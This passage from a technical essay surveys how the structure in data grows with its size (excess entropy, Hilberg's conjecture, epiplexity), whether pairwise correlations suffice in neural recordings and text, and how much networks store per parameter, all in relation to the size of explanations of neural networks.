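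If the statistics stay the same throughout the sequence, S₁(n) must grow more slowly than n, because any part that grew in proportion to n would belong to s. The excess entropy of such data can still grow almost in proportion to n.

Excess entropy stays bounded when only the recent past matters. Suppose each bit in a sequence matches the one before it 90% of the time. The sequence's two halves affect each other only through the two bits where they meet, so they share 0.531 bits of information however long the sequence is.

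The structure in a sequence grows logarithmically with its length when the sequence depends on a fixed number of unknown parameters. In the earlier example of a coin with an unknown bias, the two halves of 1,000 flips share about 3.4 bits. The two halves of 100,000 flips share about 6.7 bits, because a longer first half gives a more precise estimate of the bias. With k unknown parameters and n observations, the excess entropy grows as (k/2) · log₂ n, so a hundredfold increase in data adds about 3.3 bits per parameter. Stating the parameters takes about as many bits as the excess entropy, so the two grow together for data of this kind.

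Power-law growth occurs when more data keeps revealing new parameters. Bialek and colleagues show all three classes in simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. In one chain, each spin interacts with its neighbours at a fixed strength, and S₁ is constant. In another, the strength changes at random every 400,000 spins, so an observer must relearn it each time, and S₁ grows logarithmically. The last chain adds interactions between distant spins, which are weaker on average the farther apart the spins are. S₁ then grows as a power law, because longer blocks reveal weaker interactions over longer distances.

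Growth that follows a power law over the measured range may still slow later. *Thinking about the brain* notes that when the number of parameters is finite but large, the information to be learned grows in proportion to that number. The structure in a language with a billion separate facts could grow as a power law until the data had covered most of them, and then level off. Bialek and colleagues suggest that real learning tasks may have so many parameters that nobody observes the eventual slowdown.

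### Measurements on text

Hilberg's conjecture, from 1990, places natural language in the power-law class. In its original form, the conjecture is that the total entropy of a text grows as a power of its length, so each further character eventually becomes almost perfectly predictable. The relaxed version allows every character to remain somewhat unpredictable and requires only that the information shared by the two halves of a text grow as a power of the text's length. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* finds the same behaviour in Claude Shannon's experiment on how well people can predict English text.

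Hilberg estimated the exponent at about 0.5 from sequences of at most 100 characters. Estimating it for longer texts is difficult because almost every long passage occurs only once, so nobody can count how often passages follow one another. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) provided a way to compute an upper bound on the exponent but not a lower bound, and an upper bound alone cannot rule out logarithmic growth.

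A 2015 study by Łukasz Dębowski used general-purpose compression and found an exponent of about 0.95 for millions of tokens. A compressor's output is always longer than the true entropy, and Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, argue that this inflates the exponent. They also discuss a 2024 estimate of 0.82 for sequences of up to 200 tokens. Its estimator was so biased that 50 tokens appeared to share less information with the next 150 tokens than with the next 50 alone, which is impossible.

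Chen and colleagues replace the compressor with a language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B. They split passages from Wikipedia and from books published before 1919 in two, then compute the negative log probability the model assigns to the second part with and without the first part as context. The average difference estimates the information the two parts share. The model predicts text as if it began at the start of a sentence, but the second part often begins mid-sentence, so they correct the predictions for its first two tokens using counts of token pairs. A second estimator avoids this problem by comparing the true continuation with continuations from other passages.

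Both estimators show power-law growth over thousands of tokens. For passages split into unequal parts, the fitted exponents range from about 0.6 to 0.83. Chen and colleagues think the true exponents are higher, because a model that makes poor use of distant text misses some of the shared information, and misses more in longer passages. Estimates made with two other models, DeepSeek V3 Base and the smaller LLaMA 3.1 70B, are indeed lower for long passages. Even so, the growth estimated with the 70B model is closer to a power law than to a logarithm.

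They also prove that a network's memory of the text it has processed must hold at least as much information as that text shares with the text that follows. A standard transformer's memory grows with every token. State space models have a fixed-size memory, so they need to be larger to handle longer texts equally well. Much of the information measured here is therefore held in a network's temporary memory while it processes text, and may never enter its weights.

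### Facts and words

*Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011) links Hilberg's conjecture about excess entropy to two power laws, one for vocabulary and one for the number of facts that a reader can infer from a text. Dębowski models facts as random variables and describes simple artificial processes that obey all three laws.

A made-up text shows why the laws occur together. Suppose each sentence answers one yes-or-no question from an endless list. A coin toss fixes each answer permanently, and the k-th most common question appears with frequency proportional to k^(−1.25). The number of different questions answered in n sentences then grows as about n^0.8. If each question has its own word, the vocabulary grows at the same rate. The information shared by the two halves of the text also grows at this rate, because they share one bit for each question that both answer. A list of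 the answers would grow at this rate too, since each answer takes one bit to state and saves one bit every time its question appears.

*There Are Fewer Facts Than Words* (2022) explains Dębowski's theorem that the number of independent facts a text describes is at most roughly the number of distinct words it uses. Estimates of mutual information give another upper limit on the number of facts. For natural language, both limits grow roughly as n^0.8, where n is the length of the text, so they are about 40 times higher for a text a hundred times longer.

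The theorem does not show that natural language comes close to this limit, and Dębowski acknowledges that nobody can be sure how many such facts natural language contains. It compares growth rates for very long texts, so it gives no number for a particular text. Facts also count regardless of their subject, so an arbitrary choice that an author makes once and then repeats, such as a character's name, could count as much as a fact about the world.

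### Scaling laws derived from correlations

A language model's loss, its average surprise per token, usually falls as a power of the amount of training text. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), Dębowski derives this neural scaling law from the statistics of words, with separate assumptions at each step. Zipf's law, that a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank, leads to Heaps' law, that vocabulary grows as a power of text length. If the entropy of text also grows as a power of its length, as in Hilberg's hypothesis, then limits on data, parameters and computation produce the scaling law.

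Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, consider this model highly stylized and doubt how well it represents long-range dependence. Their own theory predicts the exponent from two measurements on text. The first is how quickly the uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text:

H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^(−γ)

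H(n) is the average surprise of a token given the n tokens before it. The second measurement is how quickly correlations weaken with distance. For every pair of tokens, a table compares how often the two occur n positions apart with how often they would if they were independent. The strength of the strongest pattern in this table falls as n^(−β).

A sample of P tokens contains chance correlations of strength about 1/√P. A network can learn to use tokens n positions back only when the real correlations at that distance exceed this noise, which limits the usable distance to about P^(1/(2β)). The number of tokens needed to learn a correlation is therefore inversely proportional to the square of its strength, as in the earlier break-even calculation for weak correlations. If the network quickly learns to use everything within the usable distance, its loss exceeds the lowest possible value by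 an amount proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

They test the prediction on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, decline in uncertainty | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β, decline in correlation | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent for the loss, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Increase in usable distance with 100 times the data | 14-fold | 12-fold |
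| Decrease in avoidable loss with 100 times the data | 2.3-fold | 1.9-fold |

The predicted exponents agree well with the learning curves of transformers trained from scratch on each collection. A stricter test is to plot a separate learning curve for each context length. When rescaled by the same two exponents, these curves approximately coincide.

The first measurement by Cagnetta and colleagues implies a growth rate for excess entropy, although they do not calculate excess entropy itself. Summing H(n) − H(∞) over the first n positions gives S₁(n), which grows as n^(1−γ), so the exponent is 0.675 for TinyStories and 0.735 for WikiText. Both exponents fall within the range that Chen and colleagues found with much longer passages and a different method, which makes it less likely that the power law comes from a flaw in one estimator.

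The theory has only passed tests at distances of a few tens of tokens, and it is not known whether it holds for models that train on trillions of tokens and read more than 100,000 at a time. In WikiText, correlations beyond about 32 tokens follow a different power law. A power-law learning curve is also weak evidence by itself that the data has power-law structure. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on random walks over graphs showed such curves, although the data had no explicit power law.

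### Epiplexity

Excess entropy measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure for observers with limited computing power. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the expected surprise of the data under it. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the dataset, and the remaining surprise is its time-bounded entropy. This is the two-part total of minimum description length with a time limit added. Epiplexity counts the bits that describe structure, so it resembles naming cost more closely than excess entropy does.

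An experiment with cellular automata shows the difference between entropy and epiplexity. Each automaton is a row of cells that update together by a simple rule, and a network has to predict the row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the pattern is regular and both quantities are low. Under rule 30, the network can't learn to predict the result, so entropy is high and epiplexity is close to zero. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that the network can partly learn, so epiplexity is high.

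Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The simpler method measures the area between the loss curve and the final loss, over all the training data. This area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. This estimate relies on a heuristic argument. A more rigorous method trains a student network on text generated by a teacher network and counts the bits needed to send that text to the student. It produces an actual description of the student, takes two to ten times as long, and usually gives an estimate several times smaller. The two methods rank datasets similarly.

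Measured with the more rigorous method, using networks of up to 160 million parameters, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. The images contained the most total information, but more than 99% of it was random detail in individual pixels. Even in text, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the total information. Text also ranked first in estimates, based on published scaling laws, of the epiplexity of a trillion tokens of text, images or video.

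The simpler method also gives a growth law. Suppose that after t tokens the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by (t/D₀)^(−b), where D₀ and b depend on the data. Over a dataset of D tokens, these excesses add up to D₀ᵇ · D^(1−b) / (1 − b). Subtracting the final excess, D times over, leaves

epiplexity ≈ b / (1 − b) · D₀ᵇ · D^(1−b)

Finzi and colleagues obtain this formula for the case where computing power is not the limit. Cagnetta and colleagues predict exponents of 0.185 and 0.141, for which a hundredfold increase in data multiplies epiplexity by about 43 and 52, respectively. If a network trained on a trillion tokens could still reduce its loss by 0.1 bits per token, the epiplexity of its data would be about 16 billion bits, using the WikiText exponent.

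These exponents also suggest a value for a in the earlier growth law, N^(1/a), for correlations worth naming. Setting 1/a equal to 1 − b gives a ≈ 1.23 for TinyStories and a ≈ 1.16 for WikiText. An explanation that followed this law would leave out four to six times as many bits of structure as it stated. This estimate is only a rough guide because it combines results from two papers that were not about explanations.

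The growth law assumes that the loss follows a power law, so it is not independent evidence for one. The area under the loss curve may also measure slow learning, since a network that takes a billion tokens to learn a 200-bit rule produces a large area even though the rule is short. Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow at least logarithmically with the size of the data, under a standard assumption from cryptography. Logarithmic growth is far slower than the growth they see in some natural data.

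An observer with more computing power usually finds more structure in data, but can also find a shorter description. On the cellular automaton rule 54, networks with small computing budgets learned more about the moving patterns as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, a network that simulated the automaton step by step did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues accept that a simulation of basic physics might likewise describe natural data with a much shorter program, but no realistic observer could run it.

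### A hundred times more data

The estimates of growth measure different things, and most of them concern longer texts, not larger collections.

| What grows | Basis | What becomes 100 times larger | Exponent | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information shared by two parts of a text | Hilberg's original estimate | Length of text | 0.5 | 10-fold |
| Same | Chen and colleagues | Length of text | 0.6 to 0.83 | 16- to 46-fold |
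| Same | Inferred from Cagnetta and colleagues | Length of text | 0.675 and 0.735 | 22- and 30-fold |
| Same | Dębowski's compression estimate | Length of text | 0.95 | 79-fold |
| Upper limit on independent facts | *There Are Fewer Facts Than Words* | Length of text | 0.8 | 40-fold |
| Epiplexity | Finzi and colleagues, with the exponents from Cagnetta and colleagues | Size of dataset | 0.815 and 0.859 | 43- and 52-fold |

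In all of these estimates, structure keeps growing with the data, which counts against the view that a fixed set of latent variables accounts for nearly all of the structure. It grows more slowly than the data, but often only moderately so. At an exponent of 0.8, a hundredfold increase in data reduces structure per token by 60%. At 0.95, it reduces it by only about 20%, which would be hard to distinguish from proportional growth in practice.

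### From shared information to stated correlations

Excess entropy leaves out whatever is the same in every text. For example, someone who knows English learns nothing about the second half of a novel from seeing that u follows q in the first half. The rule adds nothing to the excess entropy of novels, but an explanation still needs bits to state it. The earlier example of the 50 image patches is more extreme, because each input has only one shared bit, but the rule takes a million bits to state. The naming cost can therefore be very high even when the excess entropy within inputs is low.

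For the same reason, estimates of excess entropy depend on what the observer already knows. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution* notes that researchers must decide whether they are modelling one style of one language or any style of any language. Chen and colleagues measure what one part of a passage reveals about another when the general statistics of text are already known. Their measure includes the characters' names in a particular novel but not the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" in text generally. A general-purpose compressor starts with no knowledge of English, so its estimate includes such facts. That makes the exponent of 0.95 the most relevant to naming cost, but Chen and colleagues believe it is too high.

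Data with high excess entropy can have correlations that take few words to state. If each input is 500 random bits followed by an exact copy, its two halves share 500 bits, but an explanation can state the pattern in one short sentence.

Excess entropy does limit the total surprise of a whole dataset. Suppose an observer knows none of the dataset's regularities in advance, and let S(N) = s · N + S₁(N) be the entropy of its N tokens for that observer. No description can be shorter than the entropy on average, so for an explanation that has to account for the data itself,

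naming cost + surprise left ≥ s · N + S₁(N)

The s · N bits are unavoidable. The bits used to state regularities and the avoidable surprise must total at least S₁(N), so if S₁(N) follows a power law, their sum must grow at least that fast. But the explanation can state fewer regularities, which takes fewer bits and leaves more surprise. It can also average over unknown facts instead of stating them, as with the coin's bias. And if a network's outputs don't depend on most of the structure in its inputs, an explanation of those outputs can omit that structure.

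Limits on computing power weaken the connection further. If a short secret key generated a long sequence that looks random, the two halves of the sequence would share information about the key, but no practical explanation could use that information.

Epiplexity accounts for these limits, but it measures the structure of a dataset rather than an explanation of a particular network. It can overstate the naming cost because it includes structure the network never uses and any general methods of calculation the best program needs. It can also understate the naming cost because the program with the smallest total may leave out correlations that a rare failure depends on.

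## Whether correlations between pairs are enough

The number of correlations an explanation has to include also depends on how many variables each correlation involves. If pairs account for nearly all the structure in natural data, a complete list grows only with the square of the number of variables. If larger groups matter too, the list can grow exponentially, because each additional variable doubles the number of possible groups.

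### Structure that no pair reveals

Three bits can depend on each other even when every pair is independent. This happens when the bits take only the combinations with an even number of 1s (000, 011, 101 and 110), each with probability 1/4. Any two of the bits take all four of their possible values equally often, but together they determine the third. The separate entropies add up to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit. A network that outputs 1 when the number of 1s is odd, and 0 otherwise, always outputs 0 on this data. An estimate that treats the bits as independent gives an average output of 1/2, and stating the correlation of every pair doesn't change the estimate, because those correlations are all zero.

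Language can behave similarly. Suppose every film review calls the film "good" or "bad", and half of each kind put "not" in front. Then whether the reviewer liked the film can't be predicted from the adjective alone or from "not" alone, but it can from the two together. In real reviews "not" is less common, so the adjective alone carries some information.

A single pattern of this kind takes few bits to state. Specifying three of 1,000 variables takes about 27 bits, and specifying ten takes about 78. An exact parity rule saves one bit per input, however many variables it involves. At most 999 independent parity rules can hold among 1,000 fair bits, and stating all of them takes less than a million bits, because each rule can be stated with one yes or no per variable.

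There can be many more weak correlations among larger groups than between pairs. But total correlation limits how much the list of correlations can save, so in the best explanation of 1,000 fair bits, the list can be no longer than 999 bits times the number of inputs. In the worst case, higher-order correlations would make the list about as large as the dataset.

Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, use a method that measures how much each order contributes. For each K, they take the most random distribution that matches all the correlations among groups of up to K variables. This is called a maximum-entropy model, and it extends the presumption of independence to data for which some correlations are already known. If its entropy is S_K, then order K contributes

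I_K = S_(K−1) − S_K

and the contributions of all orders above the first add up to the total correlation. For the three parity bits, S₁ and S₂ are both 3 bits and S₃ is 2 bits. Pairs contribute nothing, and the triple contributes the whole bit.

### Ten cells from a retina

Recordings of neurons are the best-studied natural test. A neuron either fires or stays silent in a short enough window, so each neuron supplies one bit per window. Schneidman and colleagues recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina while showing it films of natural scenes, and divided the recording into 20-millisecond windows. The pairs were nearly independent, with 90% of the correlation coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. But a model with fully independent cells predicted that ten of them would fire together once every three weeks, whereas this happened several times a minute.

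Stating the correlations between pairs removed most of this error. For a group of ten cells, the pairwise model needs 55 numbers, one for each cell's firing rate and one for each of the 45 pairs, while a full table of the 1,024 possible patterns needs 1,023. Across 250 groups of ten, the pairwise model captured about 90% of the total correlation. It did about as well on guinea pig retinas, and captured over 95% in cultured neurons from the cortex.

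These results seem to favour a short list. However, Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, showed that a pairwise model will fit almost any small group of variables that are rarely active. Let p be the average probability that a neuron fires in a window, and N the number of neurons. The information in pairs of simultaneous spikes grows roughly as (Np)², and what the pairwise model misses grows roughly as (Np)³. The share of the total correlation that it misses is therefore about

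Δ ≈ g · (N − 2) · p

where g depends on the strength of the correlations among pairs and triples but not on N or p. When Np is much less than 1, three neurons hardly ever fire in the same window, so interactions among three have little effect. The error then grows in a straight line as neurons are added, whatever the true distribution is. Such a result reveals nothing about larger groups.

To learn about a large population, researchers need to test groups of many more than 1/p neurons. Roudi and colleagues estimate that Np was about 0.35 in the retinal experiment, so the crossover at 1/p was about 29 cells, nearly three times the size of the groups tested. Shorter windows make p smaller and the pairwise model more accurate, but neighbouring windows then become strongly correlated, and the model ignores those correlations.

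The same warning should apply to text. A variable that records whether a particular rare word appears in a sentence is almost always 0. A pairwise model would probably fit ten such variables well, but that would be very little evidence of whether pairwise correlations are enough for a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

### Larger groups of neurons

Reviews disagree about how well pairwise models work for populations of around 100 neurons. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025) calls them extremely successful at that size, while *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) concludes that they systematically fail as populations grow. The reviews may partly disagree about what counts as success, since a model can reproduce many features of a population's activity and still miss some of its structure.

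Hegade (2026), in *Higher-order interactions renormalize the thermodynamic signature of neural population codes*, measured how much adding triples improves a pairwise model of 8 to 20 retinal cells from salamanders and marmosets. Triples improved predictions on windows not used for fitting, and in both species the improvement was largest for groups of 20. For 20 salamander cells, it was about 0.045 bits per window. Triples add 1,140 numbers to the pairwise model's 210. At ½ log₂ N bits per number, stating the additional numbers would save bits overall only after about 230,000 windows, or roughly 75 minutes of recording.

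When the retinas were exposed to random flicker instead of natural films, adding a selected set of triples improved the predictions by at most about 0.0014 bits per window. Much of the higher-order structure therefore seems to come from the natural scenes, which makes the result more relevant to networks that process natural data.

Higher-order structure can sometimes be described without listing triples. Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014), in *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, modelled up to 120 salamander neurons. One of their models matches the correlations between pairs and how often each possible number of neurons fires at once. For 120 neurons, these frequencies add only about 120 numbers to the 7,140 for the pairs, but they constrain correlations of every order.

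Hegade's results show how much the form of the description can matter. He compared models of 18 salamander cells using a statistic from the physics of heat that depends on how widely the log probabilities of different patterns vary. Adding all 816 triples lowered the statistic's peak by 0.031. Adding only the 108 triples with the strongest correlations lowered it by just 0.003, because the effect was spread over many weak triples. Matching the number of active cells, without any triples, lowered it by 0.028. In groups of 14 or more marmoset cells, however, matching the number of active cells reproduced only 53% to 74% of the triples' effect.

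*Probabilistic Models, Compressible Interactions, and Neural Coding* finds a similarly short description in the retina, where about N numbers can describe how N neurons influence one other neuron, even though the influence is not pairwise. An explanation of such data would not have to consider triples of neurons, then groups of four, and so on.

*How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) argues that whether a low-order model is adequate depends on the resolution of the measurements as well as on the underlying mechanism. In text, for example, the name "Obama" is a correlation among five variables if each letter is a variable, but if the whole name is one token, its frequency is a fact about a single variable. The list of tokens then already contains the fifth-order correlation, so an explanation of a network that takes tokens as input doesn't have to state it again.

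### A few pairs among millions

Even if correlations between pairs were enough, a large population has too many pairs to list. Lynn, Yu and colleagues (2023) propose choosing the set of correlations whose maximum-entropy model has the lowest entropy, in *Exactly solvable statistical physics models for large neuronal populations*. This set gives the shortest description of the data, not counting the bits needed to state the correlations. Finding the best set is usually infeasible, but it becomes easy if the chosen pairs form a tree (a connected network without loops), as with Labouriau's forests.

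*Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity* (2024) applies the method to 1,485 neurons in the hippocampus of a mouse running through a virtual environment. Only 9% of the about 1.1 million pairs of neurons share a significant amount of information. The best tree uses 1,484 pairs and removes 26.2 bits of entropy per video frame, which is 14.4% of the entropy the neurons would have if they were independent. A random tree removes less than a fiftieth as much.

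There are N^(N−2) possible trees on N neurons, so picking one takes about 15,600 bits. Including the strength of each link, the tree would save as many bits as it takes to state after about 870 frames, or half a minute of recording. Successive frames are not independent, so the real number would be somewhat higher.

*Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops* (Carcamo and Lynn, 2024) extended the method to networks with some loops and about two links per neuron. In 45 recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual system of mice, these links made up 0.04% of all pairs and removed 10.9% of the independent entropy. Random networks of the same kind removed 0.5%.

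At a coarser scale, Weaver, Faskowitz and colleagues (2025) analysed brain scans of 99 adults in *Quantifying the compressibility of the human brain*, dividing each brain into 100 regions. They added one correlation at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the entropy most. 1.4% of the 4,950 pairs gave half the reduction that all the pairs give together, and 9% gave 90%. The most useful correlations were often not the strongest, because the ones already chosen could predict many of the strong ones.

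| Study | Variables | Correlations stated | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneidman and colleagues | 10 retinal cells | All 45 pairs | About 90% of the total correlation |
| Lynn and colleagues | 1,485 hippocampal neurons | 1,484 of 1.1 million pairs | 14.4% of the independent entropy |
| Carcamo and Lynn | About 10,000 visual neurons | About 20,000 of 50 million pairs | 10.9% of the independent entropy |
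| Weaver and colleagues | 100 brain regions | About 450 of 4,950 pairs | 90% of what all pairs capture |

The percentages are not comparable. Independent entropy includes randomness that no correlation could remove, so 14.4% of it might be most of the total correlation or only a small part. We can't tell which, because nobody can calculate the true joint entropy of 1,485 neurons from a 39-minute recording. The figure for brain regions compares some pairs with all pairs, under a model that has no higher-order interactions, so we cannot use it to tell whether pairwise correlations are enough.

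A tree has one link per neuron and the networks with loops have two, so the number of links grows in proportion to the number of neurons, not its square. In the hippocampus, the best tree removed a larger share of the entropy as the population grew, with no sign of levelling off at about 1,000 neurons. Larger populations contained more of the rare, very informative pairs.

The tree reproduces the strong correlations and much of the tendency of many neurons to fire at once, but it underestimates the weak and negative correlations, which make up the great majority. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) predicted each neuron's activity in the same recording from a weighted sum of other neurons' activity. To reproduce the typical neuron's correlations with all the others, the model needed 214 inputs. Doing this for every neuron would take roughly 300,000 weights,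 about 200 times the number of links in the tree.

With those inputs, the model accounted for over 90% of a typical neuron's entropy. It also predicted 99.85% of the correlations among three neurons to within experimental error, though it was fitted only to pairs. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, five inputs were enough for the typical neuron, but they accounted for only 62% of its entropy.

*Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (2026) warns that such high percentages do not rule out higher-order interactions in how a neuron responds to its inputs. If some combinations of inputs rarely occur, a simple sum can predict the neuron well without matching how it would respond to those combinations. Estimates of rare failures might depend on those responses.

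Pairwise models may also succeed for reasons unrelated to neurons. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) found that these models fit strongly coupled random networks surprisingly well, even though the networks were not limited to pairwise interactions. This makes it more plausible that pairwise models could describe other natural data well, but it also makes a good fit weak evidence about what produced the data.

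### Pairs of pixels

In images, covariances don't fully describe how pairs of pixels are related, because a pixel has many levels of brightness. Suppose two pixels differ from the average brightness by the same amount, equally likely to be 1 or 3 units, but each is independently brighter or darker at random. Their covariance is zero, yet they share one bit of information, since the size of one difference reveals the size of the other. Photographs have similar structure because contrast varies from place to place, so large differences tend to occur together.

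Covariances can take few numbers to state. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has about 500 billion pairs of pixels, but if the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance and direction between them, about two million numbers give the covariance of every pair. Much of this structure is smoothness, which can account for many bits. For example, if two neighbouring pixels follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.95, they share about 1.7 bits.

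But smoothness leaves out most of what makes a picture recognisable. A computer can break a photograph into waves, keep the strength of each wave and shift each one by a random amount. The resulting image has the same covariances at each distance and direction, but it looks like clouds or smoke, with no edges or objects. So covariances could account for a large share of an image's total correlation and still do little to explain how a network recognises a dog.

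### What networks learn first

Training experiments provide evidence about which statistics networks use. Refinetti and colleagues proposed in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) that classifiers trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) use low-order statistics first and higher-order ones later. A network would first learn the average image in each class, then the covariances between pairs of pixels, and later the correlations among three or more pixels.

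In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial data that matched the low-order statistics of the training set and was otherwise as random as possible. Networks learned to do well on this data early in training but later lost the ability. The researchers also altered images from one class so that their low-order statistics matched those of a second class. Early in training, networks classified the altered images as the second class.

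In text, the equivalent statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs of tokens and longer sequences. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made copies of a body of text that preserved interactions among tokens only up to a chosen order. Transformers learned the low-order interactions first, and their error on these stopped improving while they were still learning the higher-order ones.

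According to *Position*, a 2026 position paper, Chang and Bergen found in 2025 that language models develop a subnetwork for pairs of neighbouring tokens early in training. Michaelov and colleagues found that very early predictions follow the frequencies of single tokens. These findings extend the pattern to language models but do not measure how much a finished model's performance depends on each order.

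The position paper suggests that networks might learn low-order patterns early because those patterns are frequent in natural data, rather than because they are low-order. In text, a pair of neighbouring tokens occurs at least as often as any longer sequence that contains it, so a network that learned by frequency alone would still tend to learn pairs before triples. Frequency also matters for learning facts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes work from 2025 in which models learned facts only after a long plateau, whose course depended on how often different people or things appeared in the data.

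The early results suggest that a short list of pairs might explain a network at the start of its training. An explanation of a fully trained network, however, must include some higher-order structure. If pairs were enough to explain its performance, it should still do well on data that preserves them, but Belrose and colleagues found that it does worse on such data than it did earlier in training.

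The number of bits needed to state correlations beyond pairs depends on what the network learns late in training. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion possible triples. A text of a trillion tokens can contain less than 1% of those triples, but a list of the ones that occur could still be as long as the text. Many triples might instead follow from a few rules, such as "not" reversing the meaning of the adjective after it. A network could learn either the rules or the individual triples after it has learned the pairs, so we can't infer from the order of learning how long the explanation has to be.

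## What networks of different sizes store about their data

A network with seven billion weights of 16 bits each can store at most 112 billion bits about its data, however much text it was trained on. A correlation that left no trace in the weights cannot change how the network computes, so it seems an explanation could omit it. If so, stating the correlations an explanation needs would never take much more space than the network itself, as the Alignment Research Center hopes.

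A correlation among the inputs can affect how often a network gives each answer without changing its computation. The weak step in the argument is therefore the claim that an explanation can omit whatever the weights do not store.

### A unit that computes AND

The earlier example of two correlated bits, each of them 1 half the time, shows how. A unit that adds the two bits and fires if the sum is above 1.5 computes AND. It fires on 45% of inputs when the bits agree 90% of the time, but on only 5% when they agree 10% of the time. The weights and the threshold are the same in both cases, so nobody could work out the firing rate by studying them. The rate is

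P(both bits are 1) = p₁ · p₂ + covariance

where p₁ and p₂ are the frequencies with which each bit is 1. The independent estimate includes only the first term, and the second is a fact about the data.

For a single unit, the missing fact is one number, which takes about 10 bits to state when there are a million inputs and so fits easily within the size limit. But when a network reuses the same parts on many different pairs of inputs, the missing numbers can far outnumber the network's parts. Suppose a network takes 1,000 bits and a context that picks out two of them, and outputs the AND of those two. Selecting one bit out of 1,000 takes about 3,000 logic gates, so the whole network needs about 6,000. For each context, its average output is the rate at which both bits are 1. There are 499,500 pairs, and if their correlations are unrelated, an explanation that predicts the average for every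 context has to include 499,500 numbers, about 80 for every gate. Doubling the number of input bits roughly doubles the size of the network but quadruples the number of pairs.

Real networks also reuse their parts. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text and can combine information from any two positions. A network's size therefore does not limit its naming cost for all possible data. But nobody trained the selection network to use the correlations in its inputs, and a network trained to make predictions might behave differently.

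### Facts that predict the loss

ARC proposes to learn whatever facts about the data predict the network's loss, and this approach can handle the AND unit. Suppose a network has to predict the first of the unit's two input bits using only whether the unit fires. It assigns 90% probability to a 1 when the unit fires and 10% when it doesn't. Its average loss is 0.94 bits if the input bits are independent, but 0.31 bits if they agree 90% of the time. Predicting the loss therefore requires learning the correlation, even though it appears nowhere in the weights.

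This corrects the estimate but does not by itself restore the size limit. ARC expects such facts to cover at least what the network could have learned, which gives a minimum rather than the maximum that a size limit requires. The list could still contain 499,500 numbers if someone had to predict the selection network's loss separately for every context.

For some predictors there is a maximum. A network that gives each of two bits a 50% chance of being 1, and ignores any relation between them, has a loss of exactly 2 bits per input, whether the bits always agree or never do. The correlation it has failed to learn has no effect on its loss. The same holds more generally for maximum-entropy models, the kind that researchers fitted to neurons. Such a model has one weight for each statistic that it matches, such as how often a particular pair is active together:

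log₂ q(x) = w₁T₁(x) + … + w_K T_K(x) − A

Here q(x) is the probability of input x, each T is a statistic of the input, each w is its weight, and A makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model's average loss is A minus the weighted sum of the K statistics' averages, so it depends on the data only through those K averages, one for each weight. At the best fit, the averages in the training data equal the ones the model predicts, so the weights also determine the training averages.

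A deep network has no such guarantee, as the AND predictor shows, but training can still bring it closer. When the unit is silent, the best probability for the first bit being 1 is about 9% if the bits agree 90% of the time and 33% if they are independent, so training would adjust the predictor's 10% to match the data. Someone who knew that the first bit is 1 half the time could then work backwards from the 9% to the unit's firing rate of 45%. The trained network therefore carries information about the correlation in a later weight, not in the unit that computes AND.

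The size limit is thus plausible for a network's loss if training has tuned the weights to every correlation that affects the loss much. It is less plausible when the network is too small to use some of those correlations. It is least plausible for a rare failure that never affected the loss, because training had no reason to adjust any weight to its rate. No experiment appears to have tested how far large networks depart from the first case, but researchers have measured how much networks store.

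### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people and gave each of them six attributes, including a birth date, a university and an employer. They chose nearly all the attributes at random, so no attribute of one person helps to predict another person's. Each person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. They wrote the attributes out as English biographies, trained networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters on them, and calculated from each network's errors how many bits of fact it must contain.

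When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held across different depths, widths and several transformer designs. With 100 presentations, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a network of 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. That is also enough for about 450 million associated pairs like "Barack" and "Obama", at 31 bits each.

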